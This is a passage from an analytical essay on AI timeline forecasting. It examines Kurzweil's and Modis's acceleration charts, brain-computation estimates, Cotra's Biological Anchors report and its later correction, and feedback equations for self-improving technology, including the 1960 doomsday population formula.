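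Kurzweil bases his best-known claim about the pace of change on this doubling. He estimates that, at the rate of progress in 2000, the twentieth century's advances would have taken about 20 years, those of the 25 years after 2000 would take 100, and those of the twenty-first century would take "on the order of twenty thousand".

If the rate starts at 1 in 2000 and doubles smoothly every ten years, the progress made in T years is

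(10/ln 2)·(2^(T/10) − 1)

The results are about a quarter to a third lower than Kurzweil's. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade reproduces his figures almost exactly.

| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Smooth doubling | Each decade at its closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| 2000 to 2100 | 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |

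The difference matters little for a claim about orders of magnitude. Kurzweil also writes that the exponent itself often grows, and a doubling time of nine and a half years instead of ten would raise the smooth total to 20,000. But the total is just as sensitive to a longer doubling time. Doubling every 15 years gives about 2,200 years of progress, and doubling every 20 years gives about 900.

Kurzweil adds that the twenty-first century will achieve about a thousand times as much as the twentieth. This is the same assumption of a doubling every decade, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

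Kurzweil also writes that the first 20 years' worth of progress after 2000 will take 14 years and the next only seven. In *Appendix L*, an online text about Kurzweil, Michael Bess continues halving the periods. After fifteen steps, about 27 years from the start, the period lasts roughly eight hours, which Bess considers absurd. His extrapolation somewhat misrepresents a steady ten-year doubling of the rate of progress, under which the first three periods would last 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years and later ones would never shrink to zero by a fixed date. But periods that keep halving from 14 years add up to 28 years, so the series describes a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2028, one year before Korotayev's date. Kurzweil's text thus mixes exponential and hyperbolic growth, which soon diverge.

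### Modis and his data

Modis, who objected to Kurzweil's hardware curves, also supplied most of the milestones in this chart. In two articles, published in 2002 and 2003, he tried to measure how change and complexity had grown since the big bang. According to Kurzweil's endnotes in *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis wanted to avoid the selection bias of relying on his own list, so he collected timelines from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. By Modis's later count, the timelines contained 302 events (Kurzweil's note gives 203), which he merged into 28 clusters called "canonical milestones".

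Kurzweil used this material in two more charts. One plots fifteen lists together as a thick band of points, and the other plots the canonical milestones. In his 2006 review of the book, Modis examined how Kurzweil had used his data. Modis had gathered fourteen sets, but two were not independent of the other twelve. Boyer had sent one of them without dates, and Modis had added the dates himself. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses, as he had said in his articles. Kurzweil's fifteenth set, taken from Modis's second article, was an average of 13 of the others. An average adds no new evidence, so the chart contains at most twelve independent lists.

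Some of the twelve lists were weak. One came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates for the whole span from the big bang to the internet. Most of the others covered the period their authors specialized in, so some parts of history received more weight than others.

Modis's audit is convincing about the fifteen lists but overstated in two respects. He claims that all the data in the chapter's graphs are his, but Kurzweil presents the first chart as his own view of the key events. Korotayev could not find a source for that chart, so he worked with the canonical milestones. Modis also accuses Kurzweil of not checking the data, but in the endnotes Kurzweil mentions several possible errors and corrects the date of the dinosaurs' extinction, which Modis had put at 54.6 million years ago. Kurzweil also discloses there that Modis supplied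 exact dates for three of the lists. He gives these details only in the endnotes, so readers who skip the notes learn only that the fifteen lists agree.

The way Modis formed his clusters raises a further problem. In a 2012 chapter, Modis explains that he sorted the events into logarithmic time intervals, which are longer further back in time. His sixth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects and reptiles, which span some 200 million years. Near the present, he treats events 50 years apart as separate milestones. This procedure pushes the milestones toward the even spacing that the chart displays on its logarithmic axis.

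### Why so many lists give a straight line

Any events spaced evenly on a logarithmic time axis will produce the chart's line, whatever the events are. An example is a list with one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, and so on, down to one from ten years ago.

| Years before the list was made | Years to the next event | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 | 0.9 |
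| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |

If a list has one event for each power of ten years before the present, the wait from each event to the next is 0.9 times the event's age, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. A different spacing shifts the line but doesn't change its slope. In Modis's list, each milestone is on average about 2.25 times as old as the next, and even spacing by that factor would make every wait 0.56 times the age. Any list whose ages are spaced by a constant factor therefore gives this kind of line, with the wait shrinking to zero at the date the list was made. A scholar who chose one event for each power of ten in 1800 would have found the wait shrinking to zero in 1800.

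People tend to list more milestones from recent times because they know recent events in more detail and remember more of them. The biologist PZ Myers objected on his blog that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, focused on the Singularity's date in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay first published in 2006. He reports that the journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about thirty years short of the present. The extended line suggested that the Singularity was happening at that moment. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have reached the same conclusion about 1800.

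Kelly goes too far when he writes that "any" graph with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity now. If major events had come at a steady rate, say one every 100 million years, and the list recorded them fairly, the line would be flat. The slope could reflect real acceleration, a fading memory of older events, or both. In his 2012 chapter, Modis conceded that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern in his milestones. An acquaintance had told him to add Facebook to the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was.

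Some of the acceleration is surely real. Human technology changes faster than species evolve, and it is implausible that the Stone Age had a long series of industrial revolutions that have since been forgotten. But it is doubtful that the acceleration has been regular over billions of years, and the date predicted by extrapolating it is also doubtful.

### Does the agreement between lists help?

In the book, Kurzweil answered the charge that the straight line depends on his own choice of events. He writes that lists by many observers and reference works show the same smooth acceleration. The weaknesses in Modis's data reduce the number of lists that support this reply but don't refute it.

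Korotayev found better support for the pattern than Kurzweil had. Alexander Panov in Moscow compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time as Modis, and neither man knew of the other's work. They had no source in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists, 9 were Russian translations of Western works and 3 were Western originals. The two lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet Panov's milestones also follow a hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2027. Korotayev writes that he had many complaints about the choice and dating of the events and began to take the lists seriously only after he saw how closely the two curves matched.

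This agreement shows that the line doesn't come from one person's taste, but it is much weaker evidence against a bias that everyone shares. Modis and Panov both worked around 2000, and both knew the twentieth century better than the tenth and human history better than the Precambrian. If everyone remembers less of the distant past in a similar way, independent lists will agree about the slope, and their final dates will fall close to the time of writing. The dates 2027 and 2029 are both within thirty years of when Modis and Panov wrote. Lists drawn up in different centuries would make a better test. If the acceleration is real and hyperbolic, a list from 1800 should point to roughly the same final date as one from 2000, whereas a memory effect would make it about two hundred years earlier.

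World population is a measured quantity, so it avoids the problem of memory. Korotayev points out that for centuries it followed a hyperbola of the same form as the milestone curve, with nearly the same singularity date. But population left that curve after the early 1970s, which is one reason he doesn't expect the milestones to reach their singularity either.

### The test of 2025

Modis used the milestones to make a testable forecast. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so the change a milestone brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next one. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these amounts of change and calculated when the next milestones should arrive. The last row of the table gives the dates that follow from Korotayev's formula, counting from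 1995.

| Curve | Next five milestones |
|---|---|
| Logistic (Modis) | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 |
| Exponential (Modis) | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Hyperbola (from Korotayev's formula) | 2008, 2016, 2021, 2024, 2026 |

Modis wrote in the chapter's abstract that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. His list has three for that century, so 2025 should have brought at least four events on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet, but it plainly did not.

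The claim doesn't quite match his own table, though. In Modis's exponential, change grows with the milestone's number, not with time. Each milestone brings about twice the change of the one before, so each wait is about half as long, and the dates converge as they do on a hyperbola. By 2022, a new milestone arrives every six days, and less than a year later the change becomes infinite, so the curve has no milestones left to count in 2025. Modis also warned that the final date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, so a strict defender could still ask to wait until the 2040s.

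Kurzweil's ten-year doubling implies a milder prediction. If progress doubles smoothly, 2025 should have brought about two fifths as much progress as the whole twentieth century. Nobody has a unit of progress to check this with. He also expected the years 2000 to 2014 to match the progress of the twentieth century, which brought airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers. That claim is easier to judge, and those years clearly fell short.

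The logistic curve has done better so far, since it predicts no milestone before 2033 and Modis still saw no obvious candidate in 2012. Oddly, though, its fastest change comes in the mid-1990s, shortly before he compiled the data, and he concluded that people born in the 1940s were living through "the world's prime". A list that favors the recent past would make almost any author's own lifetime look exceptional. An updated list would probably include the AI systems of the early 2020s, which would be too early for the logistic curve and still leave the exponential one four milestones short. Adding them would also raise the same doubt as the suggestion to include Facebook.

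## From computing power to human-level intelligence

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when a machine would think as well as a person by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs, then finding the year when the hardware curve would reach that number. They needed this estimate because neither the hardware curve nor the chart of milestones shows where human intelligence lies.

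This conversion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the work of a brain can be expressed as a number of computer operations. The second is that people will know how to program a machine with that capacity by about the time they can afford one.

### Two ways to count a brain's operations

Moravec published his estimate in *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky retells it in an invented dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's job and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave about 10^13 operations per second. From his graph of past machines, he projected that supercomputers would reach this speed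 in about 2010, so he expected human-level AI then.

Supercomputers had reached the forecast speed by 2008 at the latest, the year Yudkowsky gives, but nobody had a program that made one think like a person. The hardware forecast was about right, but the conversion from computing power to human-level intelligence was wrong. In 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, according to *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025). If hardware doubles every 18 months, a thirty-year delay allows for about a million times more computing power, so a better count of the retina's operations is unlikely to explain the change on its own.

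Kurzweil counted the brain's parts instead. In his 2001 essay he multiplied

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

and his formula for computing per dollar put that much power in a 1,000-dollar machine in about 2023. He expected supercomputers to have it by 2010. That is the year in which Moravec had expected them to reach a level 2,000 times lower, so the two forecasts agree on a date although the men disagreed about both the brain and the hardware. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000 and, like Kurzweil, got a date in the late 2020s.

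Much of the 2,000-fold difference comes from what each man counted. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection, and called his estimate "conservatively high". Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and that the vast majority fire far more slowly at any moment. Moravec asked how much computing would do the retina's job, so his number excludes nerve activity that contributes nothing to the result.

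Kurzweil also wrote that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He proposed to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would first scan frozen brains slice by slice. By about 2030, they would send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living brains to record every important connection. His forecast therefore depended on progress in brain scanning as well as in chips. The developers of today's language models instead trained neural networks on text, without mapping a brain.

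### What an error in the estimate costs

Kurzweil thought the exact number hardly mattered, because an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by "a relatively small number of years". The shift is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the error. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates are 11 doublings apart.

| Error in the estimate | Doubling every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years |
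|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 7 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 2,000-fold (Moravec to Kurzweil) | 11 years | 19 years | 27 years |
| 10-million-fold (optimists to pessimists at the 1992 workshop) | 23 years | 40 years | 58 years |

Kurzweil's argument that the choice of brain estimate has little effect on the forecast date had some merit given the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. With the 1.7-year doubling time of recent AI chips, choosing between two respectable estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date by almost two decades.

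At late-2025 prices, 1,000 dollars buys about 9 × 10^13 calculations per second, so AI chips that match the brain by Moravec's estimate cost about 110 dollars. By Kurzweil's estimate, computing power per dollar must double nearly eight more times before 1,000 dollars buys as much as a brain has, which would happen in about 2039 instead of 2023. Nobody can turn 110 dollars of chips into a human mind, so we can infer little about ability from such an estimate.

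Both men also estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, leaving out what it takes to produce one. Developers produce neural networks by training them, which takes far more computation than running the finished network for a second. Yudkowsky's dialogue includes an unnamed person who, in about 2006, tried to estimate the computation needed to produce human intelligence by adding up the operations of all the brains in our evolutionary history, and got a total of about 10^43 operations.

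### The Biological Anchors report

The closest modern successor to these estimates is a report by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, the foundation asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra released the report in September 2020 in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. The AI researcher Rohin Shah published a detailed summary under the post.

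Cotra set out to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More exactly, she asked in which year a developer could afford the computation to train such a system. She measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Her model has four inputs, and training becomes affordable in year Y when

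R·2^(−(Y − 2020)/h) ≤ S·F

R is the number of FLOP that training would take with 2020 algorithms, and h is the number of years better algorithms take to halve this requirement. S is the money a developer will spend on one training run in year Y, and F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys.

For the three inputs that change with time, Cotra used fairly simple trends:

- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, until they have cut it by a total of one to five orders of magnitude.
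- The computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years and levels off after about six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run rises from a few million dollars in 2020 to 1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output.

After 2025, these rates together multiply effective computation by about 2.5 each year. Moravec and Kurzweil tracked only the speed or price of machines, whereas here growing budgets and better algorithms account for more than half of the growth.

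Most of the report deals with R. Cotra put the brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, with a range of 10^13 to 10^16, so Moravec's estimate lies at the bottom of her range and Kurzweil's just above the top. She then allowed for the difference between evolution's designs and ours. By one comparison of energy use, human-made devices are 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their natural counterparts. But an AI system needs only some of the skills that evolution gave us, and Cotra judged that the best systems of the time were about as sophisticated as animals with similar computing power. She thought AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, was roughly comparable to a bee. On balance she raised the estimate tenfold, to 10^16.

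Shah's summary shows how she got from running such a system to training it. A neural network that uses 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers had found that the amount of training data a network needs grows as a power of its number of parameters. Cotra took that power to be about 0.8, which gives 10^13 data points. If the network works through H seconds of experience for every data point, then

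training computation ≈ 10^16 × 10^13 × H = 10^29·H FLOP

Cotra's own estimate is centered about ten times higher, perhaps because she multiplied whole probability distributions where Shah multiplied medians.

H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. For a network that predicts the next word, H is about one second, because the effect of a change shows up almost at once. For a network that learns to do scientific research by trying it and waiting for results, H could be as long as 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. These seconds are "subjective". Epoch AI explains that one subjective second is the time a network takes to process what a person would process in a second, such as three or four words of text.

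Estimates of the horizon span nine orders of magnitude, while estimates of the brain's computing power span three. At 2.5-fold growth a year, nine orders of magnitude take about 23 years and three take less than eight. The forecast date therefore depends more on the horizon, which reflects how machines learn, than on the brain. Cotra also named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

She therefore split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons and added three more "anchors" from biology, as the table shows. Each anchor's weight is the probability that it describes the working method that needs the least computing power.

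| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs by the age of 32, after adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
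| Long horizon | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15 or 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Epoch AI reports these medians. Its summary gives the short horizon 15 per cent and the long one 20, while Shah gives the short horizon 20 and the long one 15. The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough.

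Cotra relied heavily on judgment in estimating two of the anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10^24 FLOP in total, only ten times what was used to train AlphaStar. Developers could have afforded a training run of that size in 2020, yet nobody had built transformative AI, which was one reason Cotra adjusted the anchor upward and gave it little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

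The combined anchors gave about an 8 per cent chance that training would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra thought the reasons to expect transformative AI earlier, such as a cheaper route, roughly canceled out the reasons to expect it later, such as regulation or a lack of training data, so she rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. According to *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she had also put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 per cent.

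### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky's dialogue, which has the subtitle *The Trick That Never Works*, treats Cotra's report as the latest in a line that begins with Moravec and Kurzweil. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three factors:

1. the computing power available, which rises steadily on a graph;
2. the knowledge of how to build AI, which also grows but is much harder to measure;
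3. the computing power that AI requires at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing.

Only the first factor has a graph, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. Moravec spent chapters on the retina and the future of chips, and in Yudkowsky's view all that work went into the one factor that was easy to measure.

He says biology doesn't supply the third factor, because machines will use computation differently from brains. A neuron can perform only a few hundred sequential steps per second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. Chips perform sequential steps millions of times faster. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the reverse, so a skilled designer might need far fewer operations than the brain uses.

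He objects to the comparison by pointing out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Using as much of a resource as the brain doesn't by itself make a machine intelligent. But computation isn't quite like electricity, because researchers have measured how neural networks improve as developers train them with more of it. Cotra built those measurements into her estimate, but she couldn't measure how much training it would take to reach human-level ability.

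Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate based on the best method known today will usually be too high, because knowledge accumulates and developers look for methods that need less computing power. Cotra's model allows for this by halving the computing power required every two to three years. Yudkowsky checked that rate against the period from 2006 to 2021. It implies that algorithms improved about 50-fold, so a developer using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times its computing power. Yet in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks of more than a few layers. His test shows that one halving time can't describe both steady improvement on a solved problem and the discovery of how to solve a new one. Cotra had distinguished the two kinds of progress, but her forecast for algorithms relied mainly on data about steady improvement.

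His argument is weaker when he recalls Charles Platt's complaint about thirty-year forecasts, which Cotra's median fitted exactly. In the dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. If so, the forecast date was not simply getting later as time passed. Corrections since then have brought it closer.

### Karnofsky's bounds

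Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered the sceptics in general, without naming Yudkowsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of their criticisms of the report. The report treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, which is probably wrong. It also treats AI as the product of one enormous training run by trial and error, whereas he expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general.

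Karnofsky contrasted Cotra's report with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature to produce a best guess. Cotra's calculation leaves out obvious factors, so he thought 2050 shouldn't be read as the most likely year. He instead used the report to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could hold.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
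|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33 to 90% |

By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford almost any training run she considered, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. By 2100, they could afford a run that used as much computation as evolution did. Karnofsky would therefore be surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

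This is a sensible way to use an incomplete calculation, but it supports the later dates better than the early one. If computing power is abundant and many people want to use it, a long delay needs an explanation. A shortage of computing power is weaker evidence against early success, because somebody may find a method that needs less of it, as Yudkowsky argued and Karnofsky himself allowed. The bounds also depend on the growth rates used to calculate them.

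### The reassessment of 2025 and 2026

Those growth rates turned out to be far too low. In 2025 John Crox published a report card comparing the assumptions in a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander (2026) applied the comparison to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Davidson's model had added feedback from AI to AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. His report for Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency counts as much as doubling the number of chips.

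According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6 (the same number by coincidence) and better algorithms a factor of 3. Both forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the measured rate was 200 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

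Alexander puts the distance from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, to human-level AI at twelve orders of magnitude. The time it takes to cross them is

12/log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12/log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counted from 2020, the lower rate leads to about 2042 and the higher one to about 2032. With only the algorithms corrected, the crossing takes 13 years. (The lower rate doesn't reproduce Cotra's 2050 because a single rate simplifies her model, in which growth slows after 2025 and again when spending nears its ceiling.)

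Cotra warned in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers had worked directly on image recognition and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. The measured rate for leading systems corresponds to a halving every seven or eight months, so lengthening the estimate made it less accurate.

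Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the savings. He reports that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. This explains Cotra's error but also weakens the correction, because today's threefold rate may not hold for the abilities that AI systems still lack.

Two critics had come close to identifying the problem earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist thought the report mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep improving, and he mentioned in passing that its forecast for algorithms rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in about 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also criticized her use of fixed values for the rates. Using a range of values for h would have shifted more weight to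 early dates and raised the 8 per cent figure for 2030.

The faster growth changes when effective compute reaches each anchor. This table starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and keeps each rate constant.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
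| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates depend on training budgets continuing to grow at the present pace. That growth can't last long once a single training run costs a noticeable share of a country's economic output.

At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so Cotra's low weight for that anchor looks justified. Karnofsky set an upper limit of 50 per cent for 2036 partly because he doubted that there would be enough computing power by then to train AI on long-horizon tasks. At the measured rate, that reason no longer holds. His other reason, that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data, doesn't depend on the growth rate.

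Alexander also argues that results from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, rule out the shortest horizon, because systems have moved from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours without becoming generally intelligent. But METR's horizon is the length of a task that a finished system can do, while Cotra's is the length of experience behind one piece of feedback in training. A network that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do work that takes a person hours. If anything, this suggests that training with short horizons can produce more capable systems than Cotra's longer anchors imply.

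Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast would fail on knowledge rather than hardware, and that its estimate would prove too late. His claim that such forecasts contain no useful information has held up less well. Alexander sees no change of method since 2020 large enough to make Cotra's framework obsolete, and Epoch AI was able to measure algorithmic progress well enough to replace her guess. The corrected calculation now agrees with the dates many forecasters give, but that agreement does not test whether the calculation is right. Nobody has yet reached human-level AI, so the twelve orders of magnitude remain an assumption.

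Crox's result still depends heavily on that assumption. Alexander credits Epoch AI's measurements with moving Davidson's model to 2030, but the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. This replaced a conversion based on the brain with one based on what current systems can do, which is closer to what he wanted to predict. However, he admitted that the percentage was hard to establish and thought it could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent.

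## Feedback and growth that speeds itself up

In Cotra's calculation, algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how good AI has become. If AI systems take over part of the research, better AI should speed it up, so the rate of progress will depend on how good AI already is. This feedback is the last of four steps in the argument that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil share. Whether it leads to runaway progress depends on how strong it is.

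### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms. A simple equation for feedback is

dA/dt = k·A^φ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k stands for everything outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, and φ (phi) measures how much the current level of A helps produce further advances. If φ is 0, the current level has no effect, and A rises by the same amount each year. If φ is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it rises, so A grows exponentially.

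Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k·A^(φ−1). This rate falls as A rises when φ is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential, although it never stops. When φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and the solution is

A = [A0^(1−φ) − (φ − 1)·k·t]^(−1/(φ−1))

where A0 is the starting level. The bracket shrinks to zero at a finite date, and A becomes infinite there.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. In this table the first doubling always takes ten years.

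| φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 5,120 years | never |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 226 years | never |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | never |
| 1.15 | 9 years | 4 years | 101 years |
| 1.55 | 7 years | 4 months | 32 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 1 week | 20 years |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a value of φ above 1 means that growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it. We can't use the equation to predict when that will happen.

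### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on the equation

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his premise only requires A to keep rising. With φ at 0.5, each doubling of A takes longer than the last, even though every machine designs a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointing out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of an essential input.

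Vinge expected each new generation of minds to arrive sooner than the last. That implies a φ above 1 if each generation improves on its predecessor by at least the same factor. He also called the process "an exponential runaway", which would make φ exactly 1. He wrote no equation, so he probably used "exponential" loosely.

Kurzweil's equations have a φ of 1. The growth rate rises only because spending on computers, which belongs in k, also grows, so his curve never reaches infinity. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for growth that speeds up while all outside inputs stay fixed. Kurzweil's law doesn't meet that definition, because with constant spending it gives ordinary exponential growth.

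In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a more careful version of Good's argument. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting its improvements, and illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it produces fewer than one.

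Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. With logarithms to base 10, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gains 3, and reinvesting the gain raises this only to 3.0013.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up gradually.
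- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves its own algorithms and hardware, which people have never been able to do with their brains, and quickly leaves them behind.

The "speed" of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. In the reactor, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research likewise has fast and slow loops. Developers can use a better training method within months, but they may have to wait for a new factory before they can use a better chip.

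*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. The steepness of a progress curve is therefore poor evidence for or against feedback.

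### The population formula of 1960

World population provides the best-known case of a φ above 1. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois argued in *Science* that human beings differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so it might grow faster instead of slower. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

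population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This corresponds to a φ of about 2. The formula missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average, and it put infinite population at Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the Friday the 13th date as a sign that the exact day was a joke.

In the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. For 1968 that gives 1.7 per cent. Roodman reports that the real rate peaked at 2.1 per cent that year and has since fallen by half. For 2020 the formula gives 14 per cent, but the real rate was about 1 per cent.

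The size of the population took much longer to fall behind the formula, because it had been ahead of it. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway from the paper to its doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post, estimates that population fell behind around 2000. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula sound for about three decades after growth had begun to slow. For 2020, the formula gives 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

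In the feedback loop behind the formula, more people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Roodman writes that for most of history better farming led to larger populations rather than richer ones. This changed in the last century, when women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose. *End of the world in 2026?* instead faults the formula for ignoring finite resources. That explains less, since growth slowed while most people were getting richer. The feedback stopped because more food no longer led to more people, a change that two thousand years of data gave no sign of.

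Even the good fit is less impressive than it looks, because the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues drew through two millennia of population data may describe only the last 260 years of that period. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially and very slowly, then gradually faster, and only from about 1700 followed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030.

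### Roodman's model of world output

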